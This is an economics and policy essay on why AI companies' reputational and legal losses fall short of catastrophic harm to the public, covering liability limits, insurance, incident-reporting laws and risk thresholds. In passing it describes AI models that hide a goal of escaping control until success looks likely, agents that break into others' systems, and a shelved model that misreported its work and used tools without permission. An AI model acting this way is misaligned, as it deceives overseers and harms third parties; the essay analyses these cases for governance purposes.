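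Opinion polls are an even less reliable guide to what people will do. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published by AP-NORC in October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Yet more than a billion people worldwide use AI. These numbers describe different populations, but if more than 36% of US adults use AI, some of those users must think it is developing too fast.

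People can keep using AI and want the government to slow everyone down without being hypocrites, since they would achieve little by quitting alone. In the same way, a driver can vote for a lower speed limit without being the only one to drive slowly. AI companies therefore have more reason to fear this opinion's effect on elections than on sales.

### How much three cases can show

The most visible costs so far have come from people and institutions that can impose them directly. Injured users and their families can sue, and a government can refuse to buy. The strangers depicted in Grok's images had less power to impose costs on the company, despite millions of images and worldwide attention within a week. This fits the studies of polluters, whose losses were about as large as their legal penalties.

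This pattern is tentative because it rests on only three cases, and differences between them could easily explain the results. Character.AI was already losing money, xAI was about to become part of a much larger company, and Anthropic's dispute was as much about politics as about safety. Courts and regulators also have not finished with any of the three companies.

These cases are also famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI companies harm people and pay nothing. Researchers would have to start from a broad list of incidents, including obscure ones, and look for later fines, settlements and lost customers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that could supply such a list, but researchers would need to check each entry. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's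 Explicit Content* attributes the whole litigation reserve to Grok, which would overstate the cost of the backlash.

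## Why a firm's loss stops growing when the harm is catastrophic

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If lawsuits, fines and departing customers wipe out a company, its creditors can't take the shareholders' homes and savings, so a larger disaster costs the shareholders nothing extra. People still suing Character.AI face a mild version of this problem, because the company is bankrupt and they have to split its remaining assets with its other creditors. Catastrophic harm, meaning many deaths or very large economic damage, could amount to many times the value of even the largest AI company.

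### A 1% chance of disaster

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. $100 trillion is a little less than the world economy produces in a year. It is equivalent to ten million deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value US agencies put on preventing one death.

The expected harm to the public is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The release therefore looks worthwhile to them if it adds more than about 1% to the company's value. If it adds 2%, they gain about $10 billion on average, while the public bears an expected harm 100 times the size of that gain.

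The table keeps the company and the 1% chance the same but varies the size of the disaster. It assumes the company pays for as much of the harm as it can.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to shareholders | Shareholders' loss as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
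| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

In the formula for a firm's cost, r is the firm's loss per dollar of harm. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so r can't exceed the firm's value divided by the harm. When the harm is above $1 trillion, each doubling of it halves the highest possible r.

Shareholders gain nothing from making a disaster smaller if they would still lose their entire investment. For example, a way to shut down every copy of a runaway model within an hour could reduce the harm from $100 trillion to $2 trillion. If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening, this would save the public an expected $980 billion. The shareholders would lose everything in either case, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it.

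The limit is lower for a smaller company. A startup worth $1 billion that ran the same 1% risk would have an expected loss of at most $10 million.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant whose failure could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on safety if it builds.

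The second mistake follows from what each side is trying to minimize. If x is spending on care and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, then

society's cost = x + p(x) × harm

company's cost = x + p(x) × company's assets

Suppose the AI company above can halve its 1% risk for $10 billion, halve it again for another $10 billion, and so on. The first halving saves the public an expected $500 billion, the second $250 billion and the sixth about $16 billion, so society would want six halvings, which would cost $60 billion and reduce the risk to about one in 6,400. But the first halving saves shareholders only an expected $5 billion, so the company buys none. A company worth $3 trillion would save $15 billion from the first halving and $7.5 billion from the second, so it would buy one. This matches Shavell's general result that a company takes no care if its assets are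 low enough, and then more care as they grow.

The problem is milder when courts excuse a company that has taken proper care, because the company can then escape liability altogether. That rule would not be enough here, because the company would have to spend $60 billion on care to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

Shavell wrote about court judgments, but the same limit applies to reputational losses, because a company's reputation is part of its value. Backlash and court judgments together can't cost a company more than it is worth, whichever comes first.

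In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies the argument to AI. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. If so, the threat of having to pay is weakest for the events that account for most of the danger.

Whether catastrophes account for most of the expected harm depends on how likely they are. A $100 trillion disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening adds only $100 million to the expected harm, less than a serious data breach can cost. At a 1% chance, it adds $1 trillion, more than almost any other harm a company could cause. The leaders of some AI companies have publicly given probabilities well above 1% for even worse outcomes, so by their estimates Weil is right.

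### Nothing to learn from

Chemical companies can learn from what happened to DuPont, but no AI company has killed ten million people, so there is no backlash to study. Share-price studies are no substitute, because they cover events after which courts, newspapers and stock markets kept working.

Even an old industry can fail to take its worst case seriously until it happens. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the US chemical industry, quotes the head of a trade association as saying that Bhopal drew attention to "something that had not been adequately addressed before—the possibility of catastrophe." Chemical companies could still apply that lesson afterward, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to do so.

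Human extinction would leave nobody to react. COSO and WBCSD's sample scale includes more than six months of hostile international coverage among its criteria for a catastrophic risk, but extinction would bring no coverage. A manager who rated risks only by predicted backlash would have to rate extinction below a chatbot insulting a celebrity. Real managers would not do this, but only because they have other reasons to care about extinction.

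### Blame that rivals share

In 2002 King, Barnett and Lenox argued that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons." A commons is a resource that many people use and any of them can spoil, such as a fishery. Reputation becomes a commons when outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

Barnett and King tested the idea on 92 accidents at US chemical companies and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The company at fault lost about 1.4% of its share value over five days after an average accident, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. Before Bhopal, an average accident also cost other companies in the same part of the industry, which had done nothing wrong, about 0.3% of their value. In the five years after Bhopal, these companies lost about 1.1% per accident, not far below what the company at fault typically lost.

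The loss to bystander firms became negligible after 1989, when the industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care program. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and spent millions of dollars on advertising. Other research found that members did not reduce their pollution any faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that disclosure reduced the loss, since people who already know a plant's dangers learn less from an accident. Disclosure can benefit a plant's neighbors, but it can also repair an industry's shared reputation without making the industry measurably cleaner.

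The nuclear industry had a similar experience after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Shares fell across the electric utility industry. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up afterward, said that each plant operator was "a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that US regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident. The accident was not the only cause of the industry's decline, however. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it, and that nuclear power already faced serious economic problems.

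Anthropic has warned investors that an accident at any leading AI developer could hurt the whole industry. A catastrophe could hurt all the companies almost equally. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would lead governments to shut down the industry. Each developer then has about a 4.9% chance of being shut down. If one makes its own models perfectly safe, its chance falls only to about 3.9%.

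Shared blame also removes a reward for being careful. Normally, when a careless company fails, its customers go to its rivals. If the public turns against all AI companies, a careful company gains no new customers and loses some of its own.

### The price of waiting

A company that delays a product is certain to lose money at once, while a disaster may never happen. If its investors want a 10% yearly return, putting off all its profits by six weeks lowers its value by about 1.1%. For the $1 trillion company, that is $11 billion, more than its shareholders could save by removing the 1% risk completely. A real delay may cost less, because it usually affects only the next product, or more, because rivals may use the time to take customers.

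A company may also doubt that waiting would protect anyone. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, a delay changes which company causes a disaster more than it changes the chance of one. This reasoning can lead every developer to release its model even if all of them would prefer to wait. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" on safety.

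A company that speeds up the AI race by going first doesn't pay for that either. In an analysis for LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, Weil writes that it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for harm its rivals cause while catching up.

### Executives, employees and large investors

One objection is that the people who run AI companies would lose much more than their shares in a catastrophe, because they live in the same world as everyone else.

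This argument is strong for extinction but weak for smaller catastrophes. Ten million deaths is about one person in 800 worldwide. If a release has a 1% chance of causing them, an executive's chance of dying as a result is about one in 80,000, roughly a tenth of an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. If she owns $1 billion of shares and the release adds 2% to their value, she gains $20 million. Many people would accept that risk for $20 million if they thought only of themselves.

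If the 1% is a chance of human extinction, she and her family face the same 1% risk of death. Most rich people would probably turn down $20 million on those terms. But the risk will deter her only if she believes the estimate. If the leaders of five companies disagree about the danger, the one who thinks it smallest is likely to go ahead first, and the others' fear for their lives won't protect anyone.

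Employees can refuse to work on a dangerous model, but they face the same difficulty as executives. A researcher who quits gives up a large salary and may slow the company only slightly.

Some investors have a financial reason to worry about the disaster. If a fund owns 5% of the AI company and 5% of other companies worth $100 trillion in total, it gains $1 billion from a release that adds 2% to the AI company's value. If the release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that halves the value of the other companies, the fund's expected loss on those shares is 1% of 5% of $50 trillion, or $25 billion. The fund should therefore oppose the release. But it would seldom hear of the decision before the company had made it, and might have too few votes to change it.

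### Near misses as warnings

A more promising reply is that smaller accidents will cause a backlash before any catastrophe. Three Mile Island supports this. Power Magazine's *The Communications Failures Lessons of Three Mile Island* describes the accident as one in which little happened to anyone's health but "awful things almost happened." The public reacted to what might have happened. Risk researchers quoted by Barnett and King explain that a train crash can kill many people without causing wider alarm, because everyone understands trains, while a small incident in an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm if people see it as a sign of worse to come. AI is unfamiliar, so a near miss could cost an AI company far more than the harm it did.

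A government can also act before a catastrophe. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Twenty days without its main products is a serious loss for a company that earns billions of dollars a month.

This reply depends on smaller incidents of the same kind happening first, where outsiders can see them. Weil's own proposal to make companies pay extra for near misses depends on the same thing, and he accepts in the LawAI analysis that it would fail for dangers that give no warning. For example, an AI model with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it predicted that it would succeed, and a terrorist might succeed with an engineered virus on the first attempt.

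Punishing near misses can also lead companies to prevent only the near misses. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might "eliminate warning shots, without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk." Suppose an AI agent sometimes breaks into other organizations' computers. Its developer could train it to respect limits everywhere, which would reduce both small breaches and the chance of a large one. Or the developer could just block the websites involved in the latest scandal, which would prevent a repeat but leave the agent's tendencies unchanged. Weil therefore wants penalties to depend on how far measures that prevent the small harm also prevent the large one. Reporters and customers rarely have the technical knowledge to judge that.

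A near miss is therefore useful if it is visible, happens early enough and has the same cause as the catastrophe. The agent incidents of 2026 meet the first two conditions. It is harder to tell whether they meet the third, but an agent that exceeds its instructions is a plausible small version of one that escapes control.

### Customers who pay for safety

Anthropic has long hoped that AI companies would compete on safety, as its chief executive explains in his September essay. Business customers want a model that follows instructions, reports honestly on its work and leaves other people's systems alone. A company that offers such a model can charge more.

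Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a global catastrophe than against ordinary failures. A bank that switches to a safer supplier gets all the benefit of an agent that doesn't delete its files, but almost none of the benefit of a slightly lower chance of a worldwide disaster, because that benefit goes to everyone, including the careless supplier's customers. The bank would also suffer in a disaster that another supplier caused. So customers will pay for safety against catastrophe mainly where the same measures also make the product more reliable.

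### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at completing hard tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

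Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The case shows that alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, can stop a product that is otherwise an improvement. But both faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so the decision isn't evidence that the company was weighing harm to the public. OpenAI was also under pressure over the German wiki and the Australian Medicare breach, so another rogue agent would have been especially embarrassing.

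The decision was probably not very expensive either. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. It had these new products to sell until it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's staff may well have cared about the public too, but ordinary concern for customers is enough to explain what they did. A more revealing case would be a model that customers loved but that failed a test for a danger only to strangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

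### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to explain by fear of backlash. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had postponed the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

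Few outsiders would have known or complained if Anthropic had started training in November. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety. That costs money every month and attracts much less attention than a delay.

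The delay could still improve Anthropic's reputation. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. If investors had thought the delay would be expensive, the shares would probably have fallen. But a few hours of trading in a newly listed and volatile share are weak evidence, and the essay contained other news.

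Regulation is another possible motive. One of Amodei's five proposed principles for AI laws would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Adopting a short wait alone while asking for a law that imposes a longer one on everyone would make sense for a company that believed in the danger but feared falling behind its competitors, though a company that mainly wanted to influence the coming laws might do the same.

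In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the delay, Karpf (2026) doubts that good intentions are sufficient. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. He also argues that outside monitors can't restrain AI companies the way bank supervisors restrain banks, because only the supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

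The delay seems to have gained little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and so does its rivals' work. Lifland (2026), in the group's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

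The 14-day wait may matter more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait presumably because the wait applies again to each new model. The 37 days and the two to three days measure delays to different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable.

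Anthropic most likely acted out of sincere concern and a wish for rules that bind its rivals, with a better reputation as a welcome extra. But six weeks is too short to show how heavily the company weighs harm to the public. In the example of the $1 trillion company, shareholders who cared only about their own money would spend up to $10 billion to remove the 1% risk, while a company that counted the public's losses in full would spend up to $1 trillion. Either kind of company might spend $5 billion, but shareholders' fear of loss could not explain spending $100 billion, a tenth of the company's value.

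## Rules and practices that make firms count public harm itself

A government can make it more expensive for a company to harm strangers, for example by publicizing its violations or raising the damages it owes. This fixes weaknesses in one or more of the steps that turn harm into a cost for the company. A government can also require the company to limit harm to the public, regardless of what that harm would cost the company. Some companies have adopted rules like this themselves.

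### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on forced publicity comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In 2009 it adopted a common rule for sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications. It would issue one about a facility if an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

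Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A facility with $41,000 in penalties is probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but only the one above the cutoff gets a press release. Johnson compared what happened afterward at other facilities near those just above and just below the cutoff. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoffs, so employers had little reason to bargain for a penalty just below them.

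After a press release, other facilities in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 31 miles, and workplace deaths and injuries also fell, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends on the method. Either figure matters because OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year.

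In the formula for a firm's cost, a press release raises n, the chance that anyone notices. But *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that facilities improved only where unions were strong. Johnson thinks this is because workers there can use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways too, but his explanation fits the theory that reputation consists of better terms from counterparties. Fishermen downstream of a factory don't negotiate wages with it, so the study doesn't show that press releases would protect them.

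OSHA publicized dangerous conditions, such as missing guardrails, as well as accidents. This is promising for preventing catastrophic harm, because a regulator could similarly act before anyone died by naming an AI company that had skipped a safety test. The backlash would be proportionate to the danger only if outsiders understood which skipped tests could lead to ten million deaths and which could lead only to rude chatbot replies.

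### Incident reports that the public can't read

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier AI models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice or by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

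The deadlines in the table come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025).

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
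| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

Both states also require firms to warn the relevant authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws define an incident narrowly. Somebody generally has to be hurt or the damage has to be enormous, unless a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have counted as an incident.

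If a deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company can also avoid it by not looking. The EU code partly addresses this by asking companies to check police reports, news stories and incident databases, and to make it easy for users to report problems.

These reports mostly go to officials. In California the public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the copies lawmakers see may omit what companies consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. The rules therefore raise the chance that a regulator notices a harm, but do little to inform customers or reporters. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, publicly named the employer.

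Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack. Companies may also report more candidly if they don't expect press coverage. But a regulator could publish the company's name, the type of incident and the number of people hurt without describing the method.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also give employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and, in most cases, share those reports with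 their directors every quarter.

This protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover disclosures to the press or an outside nonprofit. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on the billing system would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no comparable section. The EU code gives not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy culture. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* by the European Commission, the experts who led the chapter's drafting considered existing legal protection inadequate and recommended a dedicated reporting channel.

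Whistleblowers can help prevent a catastrophe because they can speak up before it happens. Incident reports help mainly when a smaller failure comes first.

### Damages for disasters that haven't happened

Weil proposes charging companies in advance for disasters they could never pay for. If a smaller accident showed that a company had run such a risk, a court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation for the victims. The right amount is roughly

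punitive damages = harm the company couldn't pay for × chance of disaster ÷ chance of smaller accident

A company worth $1 trillion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company could pay for $1 trillion of this, which leaves $9 trillion. If the model also has a 90% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, the punitive damages for that accident should be $9 trillion × 1% ÷ 90%, or $100 billion. The company's expected cost is then $10 billion from the disaster and $90 billion from the smaller accident, which together equal the $100 billion of expected harm to the public.

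Punitive damages raise r, the firm's loss per dollar of harm, for harms too large for ordinary damages to cover. But for a $100 trillion disaster, the formula sets them at $1.1 trillion, more than the company is worth. The formula also gives no sensible answer if no smaller accident ever happens.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than about nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 10,000 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, while the two sides' experts disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

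A more modest reform would make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they had been careful. This would raise *a*, the chance that a court or the public blames the firm, because victims would no longer have to prove negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares the reform to workers' compensation. American employers became clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved in those years, though Trout argues that insurers' inspectors and engineers were part of the reason. No-fault liability wouldn't help with harm beyond a company's ability to pay.

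### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a bill today. If an insurer sees a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay $10 billion, it has to charge at least $100 million a year. A company that halves the risk, and can prove it, could save $50 million a year. Insurance mainly corrects d, the discount for delay, because the managers who take the risk also pay the premium.

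Insurers have often made their customers safer. According to Trout, fire insurers encouraged people in 18th-century Philadelphia to build with brick, and car insurers paid for the development of crash ratings. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a reactor to have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, which proved roughly right. A government report from the same period was much further off, at once in 20,000 years. But AI models change faster than reactors. Developers release new ones every few months, so an insurer's estimate of AI risk could be out of date before the policy expires.

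Trout is a research fellow at a company that insures AI, though he completed the research before joining. He acknowledges that insured companies may take more risks because someone else will pay, but argues that insurance can still help where companies already had too little reason to be careful. He cites the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in a way that makes companies safer.

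Insurers also care about liability, which isn't the same as harm. Trout describes cybersecurity cases where insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's expected payout, but the company lost a chance to fix the problem. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making liability clearer, so that insurers gain more from preventing a harm than from hiding it.

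In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risk rather than manage it. The think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) says that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from upcoming policies. State commissioners approved over 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could put a claim outside the policy just by mentioning AI. AIG, however, said it had no current plans to use these exclusions.

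AI developers can buy little insurance relative to their size. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist policies for businesses that use AI are capped at $25 million to $50 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover.

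CSIS gives two reasons for the shortage. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. They also normally rely on customers' losses being independent, as house fires usually are, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault in it could affect them all.

The US government faced a similar problem with nuclear power when private insurers refused to cover reactors on their own, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided a federal backstop. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required for nuclear plants. A free backstop would help victims get paid but wouldn't make developers more careful, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses. To preserve developers' incentive to be careful,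 the government would have to charge each one a premium that rose with the danger.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. AI companies would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect its rivals. A mutual would also partly solve the problem of shared blame, since a careful company could press a careless one to improve. Nuclear operators already insure some of their risks through a mutual.

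Even so, an insurer can't lose more than it has. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could put at most $5 trillion into a mutual insurer, and a large enough disaster would probably destroy the value of all five while the claims were coming in. Insurance could help prevent a catastrophe by paying for better safety research and inspections, but an insurer, like the companies themselves, has no more to lose from any harm beyond what would ruin it.

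### Thresholds counted in deaths

A limit on harm to the public does not depend on what the company can pay. Suppose a law forbade releasing any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people. The same limit would apply to a $1 billion startup and a $1 trillion company, even though the larger company's shareholders have far more to lose.

No current American law goes that far, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do define catastrophic risk by what happens to the public. Both also require that the harm come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

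- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The table compares the legal definitions with those in two companies' own safety policies.

| Document | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
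| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| EU code | Large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no fixed number |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (original 2023 version) | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |

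An accident that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under the state laws but not under either company's definition. Both state laws also exclude a fall in the value of shares from damage to property. In COSO and WBCSD's sample scale, a large fall in the share price is enough to make a risk catastrophic, but deaths don't appear.

These definitions still leave out a lot of harm. If a model killed 40 people in each of 100 separate incidents, 4,000 people would die, but none of the incidents would reach the states' threshold. A gradual loss of skill among doctors wouldn't count either, because it isn't a single incident. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between 51 deaths and ten million, so a company that treats all catastrophes alike has no more reason to prevent the worst ones than the others.

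The laws also don't specify how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and safety measures.

The EU code goes further by requiring developers who sign it to define and justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, and to use that level to decide whether to proceed with a model. The official who monitors the risk can't also run the research or product business that creates it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

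Bills before the US Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law when the publication Transformer reported on them in December 2026.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company that sets its own threshold can also loosen it. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, since holding back may not protect anyone if an equally dangerous model is already available. But a company is most likely to want an exception when competition is fierce, which is also when the public most needs it to keep its commitment.

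SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU code, a company should record what changed and why. Both make it harder to weaken a promise quietly. But if the main penalty for weakening it openly is bad publicity, the company is again weighing expected backlash.

The fines are too small to change this. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the $1 trillion company in the earlier example, a six-week delay of all its profits would cost $11 billion. If its framework required that delay, violating the framework and paying a $1 million fine would be far cheaper.

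Companies also face penalties for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. A developer that promises to stop training at the first sign of danger takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures." Minimum standards binding on every developer would remove the advantage of making weak promises, and would also help a careful company that fears losing customers to a careless one.

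### A risk register that includes the neighbors

A company doesn't need a new law to count public harm separately. The invented entry for a solvent leak mentioned the neighbors only as a cause of bad press. A better version might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A solvent leak from the storage tanks |
| Likelihood | Once every four years |
| Harm to the public | High: ten neighbors in hospital, valued at $2 million, whether or not anyone outside the company finds out |
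| Loss to the firm if the press ignores it | Low: $100,000 of lost output |
| Loss to the firm if the press covers it | High: 3% of revenue |
| Response | Replace the valves, at a cost of $300,000 a year |
| Owner of the repair | Site director |
| Owner of the public-harm score | Head of safety, who reports to the board |

If the company expects no press coverage and counts only its own loss, the leak costs it $25,000 a year, so new valves aren't worth $300,000. If it also counts the neighbors' losses, the yearly cost is $525,000 and the valves are clearly worthwhile. If the company would have to compensate the neighbors, it should subtract that payment from one of the two losses to avoid counting it twice.

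Adding a row for public harm to the risk register does little if managers can ignore it. The company also needs a rule, such as a requirement to buy any measure that costs less than the total harm it prevents, or a limit on public harm that only the board can waive. The likelihood scale must also change. If the lowest rating is "once every five to ten years", a disaster with a 1% annual chance looks several times as likely as it is, and one with a one-in-a-million chance gets the same rating. For catastrophes, the register needs actual probabilities and estimates of deaths.

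Under this approach, the company counts H, the harm itself, rather than changing any step in the formula. In principle, this covers catastrophic harm of any size, but a listed company that spent $100 billion to prevent a harm that would cost its shareholders $10 billion would need their support or a legal reason to proceed without it.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the public's interests against its shareholders'. Its directors could therefore defend an expensive safety measure that would never pay for itself.

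The duty does much more to permit such a decision than to compel one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a large listed company they need at least $2 million of shares. A town that lost its water to a data center could not sue under this duty unless it also owned shares in the company. Shareholders who do sue may want the directors to give the public less weight.

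Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing how its products could harm other people. On overreliance, for example, the company would have to report who checks the AI's work and whether they have enough time, records and authority to overrule it. That would be more useful than a general warning that human oversight can fail, because outsiders could compare the answers from one year to the next.

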